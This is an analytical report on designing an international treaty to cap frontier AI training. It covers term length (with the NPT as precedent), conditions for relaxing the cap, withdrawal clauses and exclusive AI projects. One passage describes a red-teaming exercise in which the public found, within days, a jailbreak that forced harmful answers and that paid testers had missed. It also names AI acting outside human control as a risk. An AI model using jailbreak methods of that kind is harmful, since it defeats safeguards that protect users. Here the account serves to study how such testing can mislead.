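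An agreement on frontier AI would involve a lot of the same uncertainty, so her findings favour a limited term. But they are weaker evidence for a worldwide ban than for an ordinary treaty, because most agreements in a smaller version of her sample had only two parties. Governments could also correct a bad coffee quota in the next agreement, but they might not be able to correct a decision to let someone build superintelligence. Uncertainty may also explain only part of the choice of duration. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* attributes much of that choice to the laws and institutions that already surround a negotiation.

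### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, gave its members unequal rights and set a date for reconsidering them. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, and all other members promised not to acquire any.

The American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. According to Onderco, America's European allies insisted on one. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind and wanted a term of five to ten years. The Swiss government thought an indefinite commitment hardly conceivable in a field changing so fast. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving that easy, and the negotiators settled on 25 years, about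 the age of nuclear technology at the time.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, argues that governments didn't know how the NPT would divide its benefits, so they agreed to try the treaty and reconsider it once they had experience.

The date gave them only limited power. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, required a conference after 25 years to choose between continuing the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Members could not let it lapse immediately. A majority of all members would decide, so no nuclear power had a veto.

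By 1995 the European allies no longer objected, partly because the United States had given them military assistance and security guarantees. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Critics thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm and wanted to keep pressure on them. They discussed extending the treaty in successive fixed periods or making its extension conditional. The United States led the successful campaign for an indefinite extension. Members agreed to it without a vote on 11 May 1995, according to a 2011 factsheet on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

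States without nuclear weapons had far more than half the votes when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension in 1995, yet they made its unequal terms permanent. Many had good reason to, since the treaty also kept their neighbours from acquiring the bomb. But after that they could no longer use the threat of a limited extension as leverage. Countries outside an exclusive AI project could make the same choice at their first renewal conference, especially if they feared a neighbour's AI programme more than they resented the project.

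Successive fixed terms would preserve some of their bargaining power, provided that the ban lapsed unless members voted to renew it.

### What a condition for relaxing the limit should do

Finke judges possible conditions by four properties. A condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when governments have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep the limit after it has stopped being useful. It should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether members have met it. It should also preserve members' sovereignty by giving them a plausible way out if they change their minds, and preferably have worked in an earlier treaty.

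These properties conflict. For example, anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. Finke ranks accuracy first because he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He ranks sovereignty second, since a member that feels trapped may break the agreement, followed by verifiability and precedent.

He grades seven approaches:

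| What relaxes the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Low or medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a member withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
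| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one author's judgements, and his discussion is inconsistent with his table on the precedent for having no condition. They still show the basic difficulty, which is that the only condition with a high grade for accuracy is hard to define. That condition is progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

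Members could ask a council of experts whether ending the limit would make human extinction substantially more likely over the next 25 years. But a government might care more about unemployment than the council does, or be willing to take more risk, and would then see the council's verdict as a loss of sovereignty. Alternatively, members could give the council a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and ask whether they had been solved. One might be to prove that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs. This would be easier to judge, but the list might omit an important problem.

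Practical tests can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten questions. None found a method that worked on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. Members who had agreed to raise the cap after the first result would have raised it too early.

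Counting AI accidents and crimes is simpler. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But a year with few incidents from today's models is weak evidence that much more capable ones would be safe, and a government that wanted to keep the limit could secretly cause incidents.

A condition ties the end of a ban to the reason for it and gives developers no certain date to prepare for. But the ban may continue indefinitely if the problem is too hard or if whoever judges the condition sets an impossible standard. MIRI's condition, which Finke cites, is an established consensus on alignment methods, and the ban could last forever if a few respected researchers never agreed.

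### Finke's recommendation

Finke doesn't choose a condition himself. He proposes a procedure for choosing one:

- Members adopt the cap for five years and found an organisation at the start to work out when they can safely relax it.
- The organisation proposes conditions that cover AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society.
- The members decide whether to accept the conditions.
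- If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- At any time, a member may withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

An agreement that began in 2028 would therefore need accepted conditions by 2033, or by 2035 with the extension.

Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The convention's members weren't ready to restrict particular chemicals, so they promised to do research first, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. The limits would start immediately, and members would set the conditions for relaxing them later, when they would also know how the limits had affected safety research.

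Finke's five-year term is short compared with ITER's 35 years, but it is only for agreeing what would count as a solution to alignment. Scher and colleagues warned that a five-year pause might not be long enough to find one. Under Finke's proposal, once members accept the conditions, the cap could stay until someone meets them, with no time limit. In effect, the proposal combines a fixed term with an end condition that members write later.

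The members have to approve the conditions because the organisation might make them too strict or too lax. Finke doesn't say what happens if members can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, but since he says the agreement should end after five years, it would presumably lapse. A government eager to resume training could then get rid of the cap by rejecting every proposal and waiting. As a remedy, he suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions on behalf of the rest.

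### Racing towards a known date

If developers are confident that a cap will expire, they can spend its last years preparing to exceed it. They could, for example, build data centres and plan large training runs without breaking a rule that covers only training. Finke points out that members might have to extend the restrictions to cover these preparations, which would make enforcement harder. The expiry date would also give developers an obvious time to lobby governments.

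A prisoner's dilemma shows why governments themselves might stop complying. Each year, countries A and B choose at the same time whether to respect the cap or cheat. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B respects the cap | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A respects the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

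If they expect to play again, each can threaten to cheat forever once the other has cheated. Let p be the probability that the agreement continues for another year. Respecting the cap is worth 3 + 3p + 3p² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − p). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 a year, for a total of 5 + p / (1 − p). Respecting the cap is at least as good when:

3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 0.5

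Two hypothetical agreements each last ten years on average. The first has a 10% chance of collapsing at the end of every year, so p is 0.9. Respecting the cap is worth 30 and cheating only 14, so both countries comply. The second will certainly end after year ten. In year ten, neither country has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee this in year nine, so the threat of ending cooperation doesn't deter them then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

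A chance of renewal can restore the threat. Even a 10% chance makes cheating in year ten unprofitable, if the second agreement might be followed by another like the first. Finke's two-year extension would do much less, because it also has a known end. Under his plan, members' main reason to comply in the fifth year would be the hope of agreeing on conditions and continuing.

Unlike the players in the model, governments are rarely certain how their rivals will reason, so they might comply for years and cheat only near the end. The payoffs also hold only if a country can recover from being cheated. If one year of cheating gave a lead worth 20 instead of 5, cooperation would need p to be at least 0.89, and if cheating produced superintelligence, later punishment might not matter. Slow detection would also raise the minimum p, to 0.71 if a country could cheat for two years before anyone noticed.

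The model also has only two players and assumes that they reach an agreement. Koremenos's 2009 working paper, also called *The Continent of International Law*, reviews research on both points. More players usually make this kind of cooperation harder, while inspections help. The political scientist James Fearon showed that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each side bargains harder over terms that will bind it for a long time. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) supports this with a random sample of treaties, in which those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. For a technology that changes every few months, a quick agreement with a flawed ending might be better than a permanent one that arrives too late.

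### Leaving early

A right to withdraw makes governments more willing to sign but less sure that others will stay. Helfer describes this trade-off in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. If leaving is too easy, members will leave whenever the rules become inconvenient, and the others will invest less in complying. If it is too hard, some governments won't join, and those that do may break the treaty when it becomes more burdensome. He cites a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau that found that 60% of 142 sampled treaties had a withdrawal clause, usually with six or twelve months' notice. More than half of the security treaties had none.

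The NPT's withdrawal clause uses the same extraordinary-events test as MIRI's drafts but requires only three months' notice. A departing member must explain the events to the other members and the UN Security Council. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the Partial Test Ban Treaty and note that the NPT's drafters added requirements. The drafters still left the decision to the departing state. North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice expired, and withdrew in 2003. Many governments don't recognise that withdrawal.

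Finke bases his shorter notice period of four months on how fast a competitor could appear. He imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to train a model at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months. Members could therefore be free to respond by the time the newcomer was ready, whereas the twelve months' notice in MIRI's drafts might make them wait another eight months.

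A four-month notice period leaves little time to persuade a member to stay, and its departure could count as the extraordinary event that allows others to withdraw. If the United States gave notice in January, China could give notice in February, and both would be free of the cap by June. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

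### When the rule protects an exclusive project

A government that prolongs a halt also holds back its own developers. Members of an exclusive project have much less reason to want the limit on development to end, because it holds back only outsiders.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose respecting the ban is worth 4 a year to a country that runs the project and 2 to a country with little say in it, while the other payoffs stay the same. The first country will comply if p is at least 0.25, but the second only if p is at least 0.75. With p at 0.5, which is just high enough to sustain a halt, the second country would cheat and the agreement would fail. Giving that country a larger share of the benefits could fix this, and so could credibly promising that it may build its own systems later.

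A fixed date would be such a promise, but it could make the project less careful. If the monopoly were due to end in 2035, the project's leaders might try to gain an unbeatable lead by 2034, which would bring back the racing that exclusivity was supposed to prevent.

Finke warns that some actors may work to keep a limit in place after safe development has become possible, which makes end conditions harder to trust. The project's members would have a motive to do this, and they would have the means because the project would have the most capable systems and so the best evidence about their safety. The project could publish its results slowly or argue that only its own staff could use the methods safely. A council of experts would need direct access to the project's research, and the council's members should not depend on the project for their jobs.

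Evidence that one guarded laboratory can build a system safely doesn't show that twenty competing companies could. A treaty would therefore need one test for letting the project go further and another for letting outsiders build the same systems.

Finke comes closest to this problem when he considers the creation of a global AI project as a condition for relaxing the limit. He assumes that everyone else would stay under the old limit, so meeting the condition would start a period of exclusivity, but he gives no rule for ending it. He warns that if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the original agreement in force by refusing.

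Withdrawal would be unequal too. A country that hosted the project's data centres might leave with its chips, its engineers and perhaps a copy of the model weights, while a country that had contributed only money would leave with almost nothing. The four months' notice would also be a weaker safeguard against the host, since Finke based it on the time needed to build a data centre and the host would already have one.

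Members could raise the limit on outsiders in steps, as Finke suggests for a halt. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and rose tenfold every two years, it would reach 10^27 after six years. The prospect of each increase would give outsiders a reason to stay in the treaty, and the project would not lose its exclusivity all at once. The project's members could still try to block each increase, unless the treaty made the increases automatic and required a vote to stop them.
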